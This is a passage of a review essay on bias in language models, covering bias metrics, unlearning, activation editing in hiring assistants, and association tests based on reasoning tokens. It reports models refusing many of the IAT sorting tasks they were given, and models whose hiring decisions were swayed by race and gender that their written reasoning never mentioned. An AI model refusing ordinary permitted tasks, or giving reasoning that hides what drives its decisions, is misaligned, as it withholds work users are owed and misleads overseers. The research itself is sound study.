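| Third | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 points |

An auditor who ranked the assistants by the bias in their vectors would get the order backwards. But in each assistant, removing men's lead in $N$ would remove their lead in score, so the claim about cause holds even though the claim about prediction fails. The opposite can also happen. If the same old hiring records skew a model's vectors and also teach it to penalise career breaks, the two biases may be correlated across models, but correcting the vectors would leave the penalty in place.

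### Word vectors and the systems built on them

Many researchers who debiased word vectors assumed that this would make systems fairer. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, knew of no research that had confirmed this, so they tested it on hundreds of trained models. They made vectors with word2vec and fastText, and used two methods to make the vectors less or more biased. One removed up to 5% of the training text, such as sentences that paired "she" with "housekeeper". The other moved words closer together or further apart in the finished vectors. They avoided Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection because it barely changes which words are neighbours.

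They then trained a system on each set of vectors and compared the vectors' association score (the WEAT effect size) with the system's gaps in precision and recall, which correspond to predictive parity and equal opportunity. Some systems worked out whom pronouns refer to, and the researchers tested these on WinoBias. The rest detected hate speech in English or Spanish tweets.

No relationship held across all the conditions. The clearest positive one was a moderate correlation for pronouns with word2vec vectors, which did not appear with fastText. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had expected pronouns to give the strongest result, because WinoBias and the association test both use career words. For English hate speech, the overall results showed no relationship but hid two opposite trends in recall. The association score and the recall gap tended to rise together when the researchers adjusted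 the finished vectors, but tended to move in opposite directions when they adjusted the training text. For gender bias in Spanish, they found no positive correlation under any condition.

The choice of program could reverse the bias in the output. Before any adjustment, English hate-speech detectors built on fastText were 10 points more precise for tweets attacking men than for tweets attacking women, while those built on word2vec were 4 points less precise for tweets attacking men.

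These results are strong evidence against using the association test as a general predictor of biased outputs. They are weaker evidence that biased representations don't affect outputs, because a test about careers and family may be the wrong one for a hate speech detector.

In *Choose Your Lenses*, Orgad and Belinkov (2022) showed how much such a mismatch can matter. They examined classifiers that predict people's occupations from the Bias in Bios biographies. Some were trained on the original data, and others on data with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation or with gendered words removed. The intrinsic measure was how easily a probe could extract gender from a classifier's hidden states.

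When researchers took this measure on the biographies, its $r^2$ with a fairness gap in the classifiers' predictions was 0.567, meaning that a straight-line relationship accounted for about 57% of the variation in the gap. Orgad and Belinkov then used the same classifiers and fairness gap but took the intrinsic measure on WinoBias sentences, and $r^2$ fell to 0.025. A plausible reason is that training on biographies had changed how the classifiers represent gender in biographies, and the change didn't show up in short sentences about mechanics and receptionists.

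Measures of output bias can be just as unstable. For each occupation, Orgad and Belinkov compared the gender gap in precision with the percentage of women in the training data. The correlation was 0.71 on the original test data, but −0.80 or −0.89, depending on the method, after they balanced the test data so that each occupation had as many men as women.

The mix of people in the test data can reverse a measured gap between groups. Suppose the data contain 90 female nurses and 10 male ones. A classifier recognises them all, but also labels 10 women and 2 men from other occupations as nurses. Its precision is 90% for women (90 of 100) and 83% for men (10 of 12). If the data contain 50 nurses of each gender and the classifier makes the same mistakes, its precision is 83% for women (50 of 60) and 96% for men (50 of 52). An intrinsic score that predicted the direction of the first gap would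 therefore predict the wrong direction for the second.

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the 2020 experiment in English with better-matched measures. They pointed out that one of the original association tests concerns mathematics and the arts, while WinoBias concerns jobs such as doctor and secretary. A model could have one of these stereotypes without the other. They therefore took the words for the intrinsic test from each task's data. For WinoBias, they used its male-dominated and female-dominated jobs, along with "he", "him", "she" and "her". For hate speech, they selected by hand from a list of the words most characteristic of hateful tweets and of each group's tweets.

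With the words matched, bias in the vectors had a moderate to high correlation with some measures of output bias and little or no correlation with others, so mismatched words can't fully explain the earlier failures. A tester can sometimes predict a system's bias from its vectors, but only after learning which task the system will perform, and by then the tester could usually test the system itself.

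### Prediction in current models

*Bias after Prompting* reports much stronger correlations in more recent models. It uses the same measure for intrinsic and extrinsic bias, because earlier studies used different ones and a low correlation might reflect that difference rather than the models. For each of the 40 occupations in WinoBias, the measure is how often a model takes "he" to refer to that occupation, minus how often it takes "she" to do so. A score of +60 for "carpenter" would mean that the model chooses the carpenter 60 percentage points more often for "he" than for "she".

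The researchers first computed these scores from the probabilities a model gave each occupation as the next words. They then asked the model multiple-choice questions about the same sentences, with or without worked examples, and computed the scores again. The correlation between the two sets was at least 0.94 in all four models (Falcon 40B, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3). On a question-answering test, the correlations were at least 0.98 for age and at least 0.69 for religion, but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

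The correlation between two sets of bias scores shows how closely their patterns match, but not whether the biases are the same size. Suppose a model's scores for three occupations are +40, 0 and −40 when measured by word probability, and +20, 0 and −20 when it answers questions. The correlation is 1, even though the bias has halved. Similarly, the larger Llama model's average bias fell from 22% to 10% when it answered questions without examples, while the correlation was 0.94.

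The results for the smaller Llama model suggest that this fall depends on how much evidence a sentence gives about whom the pronoun refers to. In sentences where it could refer to either person, the model's average bias was 46% by word probability and 49% when it answered questions. In sentences where grammar determined the referent, the bias fell from 28% to 7%. The association affected the model's answers mostly when the sentence was ambiguous.

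There are two reasons not to treat these correlations as a refutation of Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues. First, both sets of scores come from the same model reading the same sentences, so a high correlation mainly shows that the model is consistent when the format changes. Second, the correlations compare occupations within one model. A developer can infer from them that a model biased about carpenters in one format will probably be biased about them in another, but not which of two models is fairer. The 2020 experiment came closer to comparing models, because it tested whether versions of a system with more biased vectors made more biased decisions.

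*Bias after Prompting* also includes a case where the pattern reversed. When each prompt for the smaller Llama model began with statements that contradicted the stereotypes, like "all flutists are men, and all drummers are women", the correlation changed from 0.98 to −0.62 and the average bias fell from 28% to 18%. Irrelevant statements, such as "all people are alive", had almost no effect. The model's weights were the same throughout, so what it had learned in training did not alone determine its answers. However, the same approach left the correlation at 0.87 in Falcon, so developers can't rely on it.

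### Chilean surnames and consequential decisions

The August 2026 study *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* tested the prediction on decisions that matter to people. In Santiago, some surnames are common among the rich and cluster in wealthy neighbourhoods. The study used ten of these elite surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones with no link to status. It collected 8,256 responses from eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini.

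The study measured association by having each model divide 100 points among possible levels of university prestige, and then among types of secondary school, for a person with a given surname. It measured decisions using 192 invented profiles of people applying for university places, jobs, research fellowships or legal aid. Each profile contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the models scored it with an elite surname, with a common surname and with no name.

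Seven of the eight models gave elite surnames significantly more high-status points than common ones, and all eight gave them more than rare ones. These are the differences between elite and common surnames, with the effect on decisions in standard deviations:

| Model | Association (points) | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 |
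| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 |

The study set 0.10 standard deviations in advance as the smallest effect that would matter. For five models, the data were precise enough to show that any effect was smaller than that. The results for the two GPT models were too noisy to show whether the effect was below this limit, and the result for Llama 4 Maverick was close to it. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and the effect on decisions was 0.20, and a correlation at least that strong would arise by chance 63% of the time.

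Eight models are far too few to establish that there is no relationship. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.20 from eight cases is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.59 to 0.79. A study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, and nearly 200 for one of 0.2. The estimate also depends on the measure used, since it comes from differences in raw scores and the same calculation with the standardised effects in the table gives about −0.19. The study's finer comparison, of 80 combinations of surname pair and model, gave a correlation of 0.07, but these combinations aren't independent because they reuse the same models and names.

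Individual models provide better evidence than the correlation. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 had the two strongest associations, yet surnames had almost no effect on their decisions. These two cases refute the claim that a strong association must produce an unfair decision. They don't show how often it does in other tasks, and these profiles gave the models plenty of relevant evidence. In one variant, the study removed the explicit weights for the four kinds of evidence and still found no reliable advantage for elite surnames, but it kept the evidence itself.

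The study also did not examine the models' internal representations. Its association score comes from the models' answers, so it is an extrinsic measure as defined here. When the models could reply that a surname wasn't enough to go on, four of them always did, while Gemini 3.6 Flash inferred status from every elite surname and from none of the others. The study exceeded its preset spending limit by 35 cents, so plans to repeat some runs and try the prompts in English were cancelled.

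Jeliński and colleagues examined hidden states and found that shifts in them usually tracked changes in output bias after fine-tuning. Across the 21 versions of Llama that they trained separately, their hidden-state score had a correlation of −0.87 with a test of stereotyped answers (negative because a lower score means a more biased representation). But both measures jumped between the versions trained on no harmful text and those trained on 10% harmful text. The correlation therefore mostly reflects the difference between models trained on harmful text and models that weren't. This is useful for detecting a bad training run, but it doesn't establish that the shifted hidden states caused the biased answers. The harmful text could have produced both, and Jeliński and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

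### Unlearning a stereotype

To test whether biased representations cause biased outputs, researchers have to change a model's representations and see what happens to its outputs. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* did this by retraining three small open models, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3, on questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. Ordinary unlearning, which only lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer and raises that of its opposite, can overcorrect. In Gemma, it raised the probability of the anti-stereotyped answer to 100%, giving the model the opposite bias.

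The researchers therefore added a penalty for any difference between the two probabilities. Their method minimises a weighted sum:

$$L=-\lambda_1L_{\text{unlearn}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{learn}}+\lambda_3(p_{\text{stereo}}-p_{\text{anti}})^2+\lambda_4L_{\text{norm}}$$

The first two terms lower the probability of the stereotyped answer and raise the probability of the other answer. The third, shown here for a single question, is smallest when the two probabilities are equal. The fourth penalises changes in the model's responses to neutral prompts, and the $\lambda$ values set each term's weight. In Llama, the gap between the two probabilities fell from 0.56 to 0.06, and in all three models it fell by at least 85%.

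The researchers then fine-tuned each model, before and after unlearning, on three sets of records about real people. The models had to predict whether a person had a job, earned over $50,000 or was a good credit risk. Across the nine combinations of model and dataset, the gender gap in selection rates shrank in eight, and so did the gap in error rates. If each change were a coin toss, eight or more out of nine would go the same way only about 2% of the time. (The nine results aren't fully independent, because the models share the same datasets.)

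Most of these changes were small. On the income data, the gap in selection rates fell by 2% to 3% (from 0.308 to 0.303 in Llama, for example), and the gap in error rates fell by 7% to 11%. The exception was Llama on the small credit dataset, where the gap in selection rates rose from 0.050 to 0.118.

To isolate the representations better, the researchers also froze each model and gave its vectors to a simple statistical classifier. With this classifier, unlearning reduced the gap in selection rates on the income data by 0.003 or less.

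One of the study's baselines helps explain why the gains were so small. The same kind of statistical classifier, trained on the income records without a language model, had a gap of 0.326. It could not have learned stereotypes from web text, so most of the gap must come from the records, in which men and women have different incomes. Unlearning can remove only the part of the gap that the language model adds.

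The experiment moderately supports the causal claim, since fairness usually improved after unlearning. But unlearning retrains the whole model and may change more than the stereotype. A better test would also compare the unlearned models with models given the same amount of unrelated training.

### Editing race and gender inside a model

The most convincing evidence that representations affect decisions comes from an experiment that did not change the model's weights. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tried to close the gaps they had found in a hiring audit. When prompts included realistic details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points, despite instructions against bias. The models' written reasoning never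 mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited the hidden states of four open models while they read the CVs. To find a direction for race, they took the average hidden state for prompts about Black people and for prompts about white people, and subtracted one from the other. They divided each entry of the result by how much that entry normally varies, and scaled the whole to length 1 to get a direction $u$. Next they found the midpoint $m$ between the two groups' average positions along $u$. Whenever the model produced a hidden state $v$, they replaced it with

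$$v'=v-(v\cdot u-m)\,u$$

Suppose one group's average position along $u$ is 2 and the other's is 4, so the midpoint $m$ is 3. The edit moves a hidden state at 4.2 back by 1.2 and one at 1.9 forward by 1.1, so both end up at 3. Every applicant then has the same position along the race direction, and the rest of the hidden state is unchanged. Karvonen and Marks made this edit for race and gender, in every layer and at every token. Bolukbasi and colleagues' projection sets the position to zero instead of the midpoint. When Karvonen and Marks tried that projection, it damaged the Gemma 3 models so badly that they could no longer give valid answers.

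The edit reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually to less than 1. It also worked on CVs without names, where the only clue to race was membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college such as Morehouse. The edit's success is impressive because the researchers had found the directions in a separate set of short, machine-written prompts rather than in real CVs. The edit also left the models usable. In settings without bias, average acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8%. Scores on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points in three of the models and by 3.7 points in the smallest, Gemma 3 12B.

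Since the model, the prompt and the CVs stayed the same, the edited part of the representation had almost certainly been affecting the decisions. But that part encodes which group an applicant belongs to, which is different from encoding a stereotype about the group. Karvonen and Marks say that an edited model might still associate nursing with women. Their edit hides the applicant's race and gender, which would block any preference based on them, whatever its origin.

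Stereotypes are an unlikely source of these gaps. Caliskan and colleagues' vectors placed African American names closer to unpleasant words and men's names closer to careers, which would suggest a preference for white and male candidates, but the models preferred Black and female ones. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) also found a preference for women in five models given Japanese CVs and prompts, and the preference again persisted despite instructions to be fair.

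Other edits have had weaker effects. Karvonen and Marks cite a 2025 study by Nguyen and Tan, who removed race information from two smaller models. This cut the bias by only about half and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) examined predictions about demographic groups by copying part of a model's internal activity from a prompt about one group into a prompt about another. If the model uses that activity, its prediction for the second prompt should move towards its prediction for the first. For groups defined by age and political party, copying the output of all 32 attention heads (the components that pass information between words) in one layer moved predictions in the expected direction in 59% of trials. For race and religion, the same change had no significant effect.

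One of those heads represented the groups faithfully, but copying it alone never produced a significant shift in the right direction, and for race and religion it moved predictions the wrong way. Finding information in a model, such as group identity in this head, is therefore poor evidence that the model's predictions depend on it.

### Why the results differ

Studies disagree partly because they measure bias differently. Correlations are highest when both measures use the same sentences, as in *Bias after Prompting*, and they can vanish when the sentences change, as Orgad and Belinkov found. The choice of intrinsic measure matters too. Jeliński and colleagues tested how well their method and one based on SEAT, an older sentence test, could identify which versions of Llama had become more biased. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the SEAT-based method scored 0.78 and theirs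 scored 0.96. A low correlation may therefore mean only that the researchers chose a poor measure.

Tasks also differ in how much relevant evidence they give a model. Associations had their largest effect where a pronoun was ambiguous, and almost none in the Chilean profiles, which listed the applicants' merits. One would expect this of a system that predicts likely answers, since weak evidence matters less when stronger evidence is available. But relevant evidence doesn't always prevent bias. The CVs that Karvonen and Marks used contained plenty of it, and large gaps still appeared once the prompt described a real company.

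Later training can also leave an association in place while changing how the model uses it. In *Bias after Prompting*, training Mistral to follow instructions lowered its average bias, measured by word probability, from 41% to 34%, but the pattern across occupations barely changed, with a correlation of 0.99. Fine-tuning on a firm's records can add a bias unrelated to the original vectors, as with the income data. Alignment training might even reverse a preference, which is how Gao and colleagues explain why newer models favour minorities.

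Together, the experiments give good reason to believe that a model's representation of a person's group can change its decisions. The evidence that stereotyped associations do so is weaker, and the effects measured so far are mostly small. An intrinsic score can justify further testing, but a firm shouldn't use one to certify or reject a CV assistant.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

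To find out whether a stereotype causes biased decisions, researchers would have to change the stereotype while leaving the model able to tell which group a person belongs to. They could take a model that scores engineering CVs, weaken or strengthen only its association between men and engineering in small steps, and check that it can still tell men's names from women's. They would also need to measure the association with a different test from the one they used to change it, since Gonen and Goldberg showed that a correction can easily reduce bias on its own measure while leaving bias that other tests detect.

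This experiment would estimate $b$ in the formula for the CV assistant. If $b$ is 20, halving John's lead in $N$ from 0.1 to 0.05 should reduce his lead in score from two points to one, and doubling his lead in $N$ to 0.2 should increase his lead in score to four points. If $b$ is zero, neither change should affect the scores.

Two comparisons would rule out other explanations. First, the researchers would hide the applicant's gender, as Karvonen and Marks did, without changing the association. If that closed the gap but weakening the association didn't, the model would be reacting to gender for some other reason, such as its alignment training. Second, they would make an equally large change in a random direction, to check that the result didn't come from disturbing the model in general.

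Researchers have already built some of the tools for this experiment. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) breaks hidden states down into many separate features and switches some of them off. It compares features that contribute to a stereotyped prediction with features that are active whenever a prompt names a group, which is close to the distinction the experiment needs. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) adds the difference between two groups' average hidden states to a model that makes credit decisions, at strengths from 0 to 40, and counts how many decisions flip in each direction. Very high strengths could flip decisions that the model's own, weaker representation would never affect, so the experiment should stay within the range that occurs when the model reads ordinary CVs.

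The researchers should run the experiment on both detailed and sparse CVs, because an association may matter only when the CV gives little other information about the applicant. They should also run it before and after fine-tuning. If a firm trains its assistant on old hiring decisions, $b$ might fall to zero while the penalty for career breaks grows, and correcting the vectors would then not help Mary.

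## Do models that answer fairly when asked still act on stereotypes?

Even without access to hidden states, the engineering firm can ask its assistant whether men make better engineers than women. A current chatbot will almost certainly say no. That answer reveals little about how the assistant will treat Mary, because alignment training rewards acceptable replies to such questions and may not change what the model does in less obvious situations.

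A model shows explicit bias when it openly endorses a stereotype, for example by agreeing that women are worse engineers. It shows implicit bias when it answers direct questions neutrally but still behaves in stereotyped ways on indirect tests. *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) describes an example from a 2024 study by Yachao Zhao and colleagues. GPT-3.5 tended to complete "X are nurses as Y are surgeons" with women as the nurses and men as the surgeons, and then labelled such completions "wrong".

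A bias can be both implicit, meaning that it shows up without the model being asked about it directly, and extrinsic, meaning that it appears in the model's output. GPT-3.5's bias about nurses, for example, appeared in its output, where any user could have found it. Some researchers blur the distinction between implicit and explicit bias with the one between intrinsic and extrinsic bias. *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* classes its own prompt-based test as intrinsic because it treats a model's answers as a proxy for its representations.

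### From reaction times to prompts

The Implicit Association Test (IAT), introduced by Anthony Greenwald and colleagues in 1998, is a timed sorting task meant to limit the effect of people's wish to give acceptable answers. Caliskan and colleagues later adapted it for word vectors. In one part of the race version, participants press the same key whether they see a white face or a pleasant word, and a second key if they see a Black face or an unpleasant word. In the other part, the pairings switch, so that Black faces share a key with pleasant words. Researchers usually vary which pairing comes first, so that practice doesn't favour either.

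Suppose someone averages 700 milliseconds per item with the original pairings and 850 with the switched ones. The extra 150 milliseconds counts as a sign that they link good things more easily with white people than with Black people. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) explains that people respond faster to what comes to mind more easily.

A chatbot's response time depends largely on the hardware, so researchers need another measure. Prompt-based tests record which words a model pairs, how many mistakes it makes, or how much text it generates before it answers.

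### Fair answers and stereotyped pairings

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, started with GPT-4, which looked fair. It correctly replied that it couldn't tell on 98% of the BBQ questions that gave too little information to answer. It also treated groups nearly alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions, and overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people".

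Their association test gives the model a shuffled list of words and asks it to write one of two group words or names after each. Call the two groups $a$ and $b$, and the words that stereotypes link to them $X_a$ and $X_b$. If $N(a,X_b)$ is the number of words from $X_b$ that the model assigns to $a$, and so on, the score is

$$\text{bias}=\frac{N(a,X_a)}{N(a,X_a)+N(a,X_b)}+\frac{N(b,X_b)}{N(b,X_a)+N(b,X_b)}-1$$

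Each fraction is the share of a group's words that fit its stereotype. A score of 1 means every pairing fit the stereotype, 0 means there was no overall pattern, and −1 means every pairing went against the stereotype. In one reply, GPT-4 assigned seven school subjects to "girl" and seven to "boy". Five of the subjects for "girl" were in the arts and humanities and five of those for "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. In a reply about race, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant ones to "black", which gives a score of 1.

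Bai and colleagues tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family for 21 stereotypes and found stereotyped associations for 19 of them. The larger models tended to have stronger associations.

A second test measured bias in decisions. GPT-4 wrote short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to assign Julia the wedding workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for secretarial jobs and those with white names for executive ones. The decisions were less biased than the word pairings on average, but they still disadvantaged marginalised groups.

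These choices are consistent with GPT-4's direct answers. Someone can deny that women are bad managers and still send Julia to the wedding workshop, since somebody has to lead it. No single forced choice allows a neutral answer, but over many questions a model without a preference would send Julia to each workshop half the time. GPT-4's steady preference therefore needs an explanation, though it might affect the model's choices only when the model has little other information. When Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time, GPT-4 approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying humanities 100% of the time, a much smaller difference than in the forced choices.

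Bai and colleagues also found that association scores predicted decisions. Each one-point rise in GPT-4's score multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by about 2.7. If a score of 0 meant a 50% chance of such a decision, a score of 1 would mean about 73%. But GPT-4 did both tasks in the same prompt, so its decisions may only have stayed consistent with the list it had just written. The researchers combined the tasks to match each set of associations with a decision, and they acknowledge that the decisions closely mirror the association test.

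Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that, across ten models, stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decisions. The study of Chilean surnames, however, found strong associations but almost no effect on decisions.

Newer models also differ from one another. Cohen and Kincaid (2026), in *A Two-Stage Statistical Framework for Evaluating Associative Interference in Large Language Models*, used a version of the IAT with right and wrong answers. The model sees a word and two pairings, such as "male + career" and "female + family", and must choose the pairing that contains the word's category. In half the trials, the pairings go against the stereotype. The researchers analysed refusals separately because counting them as mistakes could falsely suggest bias.

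On the career and family words, Claude Sonnet 4 was 8.6 percentage points less accurate when the pairings went against the stereotype. The difference was 1.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.4 for GPT-5, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Each condition had only 80 words, so 8.6 points is about seven words. A model that makes almost no mistakes can't show much of a difference, and Cohen and Kincaid warn that finding no difference doesn't prove that a model is fair.

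### Judging people by how they write

A model can also act on a stereotype when the prompt doesn't mention a group. In a 2024 article in *Nature*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave models passages with the same meaning in African American English (AAE) and standard American English, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The method comes from linguists, who play listeners recordings of the same speaker using two dialects. The models associated the AAE writers with less prestigious jobs and judged them more harshly in criminal cases.

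*Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures* (Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, using 15 pairs of sentences such as "I'm just trying to get by" in standard English and "I'm just tryna get by" in AAE. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to decide whether each writer was a software engineer or a janitor, it chose janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE sentences and 8 of the 15 standard ones. It called the AAE writer "lazy" ten times and the standard writer three times. Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's Phi-4 Mini showed little or no difference on the job question, but both rated fewer of the AAE writers as trustworthy enough for an important task. All three models gave nearly the same answers for both dialects when asked whether the writer was likely to get into trouble.

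The researchers then tried three remedies. They told the model to ignore dialect, told it to check its answer for linguistic bias step by step, or had one model write an answer, another criticise it and a third revise it. A separate language model rated the bias in each reply from 1 to 10. These are the average ratings for AAE minus those for standard English:

| Model | No remedy | Told to ignore dialect | Step-by-step check | Write, criticise, revise |
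|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.03 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1.19 | 1.47 | 1.95 | 0.51 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | −0.04 |

Review by several models worked best for all three, while the step-by-step check made Llama worse. But the critic looked for the same kind of stereotyping that the judge later scored, so some of the improvement may just be wording that scores well. The sentence pairs also aren't perfectly matched. For example, "I am exhausted" became "I be tired as hell", which adds a mild swear word as well as changing the dialect. The study shows that dialect prejudice persists in models newer than those of 2024, but 15 pairs are too few to measure how strong it is.

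Van Koevering and Field (2026), in *It's How You Ask*, studied a less obvious signal, writing style. They took 427 real requests for help with work emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One version added features that linguists have found more often in women's language, including hedges ("maybe"), tag questions ("isn't it?"), "we" in place of "I", and adjectives such as "lovely". The other removed them. Human raters judged that 57 of 60 rewritten requests still asked for the same thing as the originals.

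The woman-associated versions generally got replies with shorter words, a lower reading level and a less formal style. The pattern appeared in four older models (GPT-4, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1), though it was weak for resignation letters, of which there were only 27. A chatbot that copied the user's style would produce some of this pattern. Van Koevering and Field found that the complexity of a request to GPT-4 accounted for at most 34% of the variation in the complexity of the reply, and usually much less. Replies to the woman-associated requests were also no more polite, although those requests contained at least seven times as many polite expressions.

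They then added an instruction to sign the document with a common man's or woman's name. The name had almost no effect, and the effect of style remained. Van Koevering and Field suggest that models may treat style as a proxy for gender and respond with a stereotype. Their result makes this doubtful, because a model that acted on a stereotype about women should also have reacted to a woman's name. The models more likely responded to the style itself. A woman who writes this way still gets the plainer email, so people who define bias as unequal results could object even if no stereotype is involved.

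Whether the plainer email is worse depends on who reads it. Van Koevering told Dunham (2026), in *AI tools may make women sound less sophisticated at work*, that an AI judge comparing replies for authority and competence mostly preferred the replies to requests associated with men. That is a reason to test the replies on managers, whose opinions matter more to the sender than an AI judge's.

### Counting reasoning tokens

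Reasoning models have something closer to a reaction time. They generate text that works through the problem before they answer, and the number of tokens in that text indicates how much computation they used. Lee and Lai based their version of the IAT on this count. Lai's research group, the Diversity Science Lab, says *Nature Machine Intelligence* accepted the paper in July 2026.

Each prompt lists the words that stand for two groups and two categories, for example men's names, women's names, career words and family words. It then states a rule. In the compatible condition, the model must put men under "career" and women under "family", and in the incompatible condition it must do the opposite. The prompt then gives one name, such as Steve, and asks for its category. Because the rule determines the right answer, Lee and Lai compare how many tokens the model uses to reach it in each condition.

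They ran ten such tests, on the same topics as Caliskan and colleagues' tests of word vectors, with 20 wordings of the question. This produced 12,920 responses per model. The first two columns of numbers below are average token counts for the career and family test. The others are effect sizes, which divide the difference between conditions by the standard deviation of the counts. A positive effect size means the model used more tokens when the rule went against the usual association.

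| Model | Compatible | Incompatible | Career and family | Black and white names | Flowers and insects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70 | 99 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 177 | 209 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 108 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 1.02 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 175 | 181 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 1.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 280 | 213 | −0.64 | −0.32 | 0.24 |

For OpenAI's o3-mini on the careers test, the difference is 29 tokens and the standard deviation is about 50, so the difference is 0.58 standard deviations. The model used significantly more tokens for incompatible pairings in nine of the ten tests, and averaged 53% more. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b each did so in eight. Lee and Lai count all ten for Qwen-3, but its standard error on the age test was larger than the difference, so nine is the safer figure.

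Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the reverse in seven tests, including every test on race or gender, using more tokens when the rule matched the stereotype. Lee and Lai think its safety training is the likely cause. They estimate that discussion of bias and stereotypes made up 88% of its reasoning, compared with less than 4% for the three other models whose reasoning they could read. Claude also mentioned "IAT" in about 16% of its responses. But recognising the test doesn't fully explain the reversal, because Claude mentioned the IAT more often when the rule contradicted the stereotype, and its reasoning was shorter in that condition.

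The refusals may be more worrying than the token counts because they affect whether a model does what the user asked, not just how long it reasons. Nearly all of them came in the tests that paired Black and white names with pleasant and unpleasant words. Each of the two conditions in these tests ties one group to unpleasant words. o3-mini refused 761 times, 85% of them when the rule tied white names to unpleasant words. Claude refused 2,756 times, 84% of them when the rule tied Black names to unpleasant words.

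### Does the reasoning text reveal the bias?

In *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to explain their answers to BBQ questions and examined the content of those explanations, which a token count ignores. In an invented example, two people of different races go to a restaurant, the restaurant blows up, and the model is asked who did it. If it answers "the person from race A" because that race is "always associated with violence", both its answer and its explanation are biased.

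Bias in the explanations often did not match bias in the answers. The correlation between them was below 0.6 in most cases, so one usually accounted for less than 36% of the variation in the other. Part of the mismatch may be measurement error, since another language model identified the biased explanations. Even so, the result agrees with the hiring audit by Karvonen and Marks, where race and gender affected the models' decisions but never appeared in their reasoning. A firm that finds nothing objectionable in its assistant's reasoning therefore can't conclude that the decisions are fair.

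The reasoning text can still influence the answer. When Rajwal and colleagues put unbiased reasoning into the prompt, all five models gave less biased answers, and biased reasoning made answers more biased. Asking a model to reason for itself is less dependable, since it reduced bias in some of their models and increased it in others. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% on association tests in some settings, while Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction.

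### What the extra tokens might mean

Lai argues that a model's final output can't show whether the bias behind it is blatant or subtle, and that the length of its reasoning offers another clue. But a model that uses 29 extra tokens to put Steve under "family" has still followed the rule and harmed no one. The extra tokens matter only if they help predict what the model does elsewhere.

Word rarity can't explain the result, even if rare words take more tokens to process, because each name appears under both rules. How often words occur together could explain it, because the incompatible rule requires a less familiar combination. A learned association consists largely of such patterns, so this is hardly a rival explanation. But it makes the finding less dramatic, because a model could have learned the pattern without any tendency to treat Steve and Amy differently.

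The results for flowers and insects are harder to reconcile with a special role for stereotypes. In all four models with the expected pattern, the effect was larger for flowers and insects than for Black and white names, and in gpt-oss-20b it was more than ten times as large. Dang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The First Impression Problem*, suggest a general mechanism in which a reasoning model forms a quick guess when it reads a question and tends to keep re-examining the problem if its later reasoning conflicts with that guess. (They call the guess an "internal bias", but it has nothing to do with social groups.) For Steve, the guess would be "career" and the rule would require "family". The guess could come from a stereotype, while the extra tokens would measure its conflict with the rule. However, *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*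 found that reasoning affects social and non-social association tests differently, so a general mechanism may not fully explain the results.

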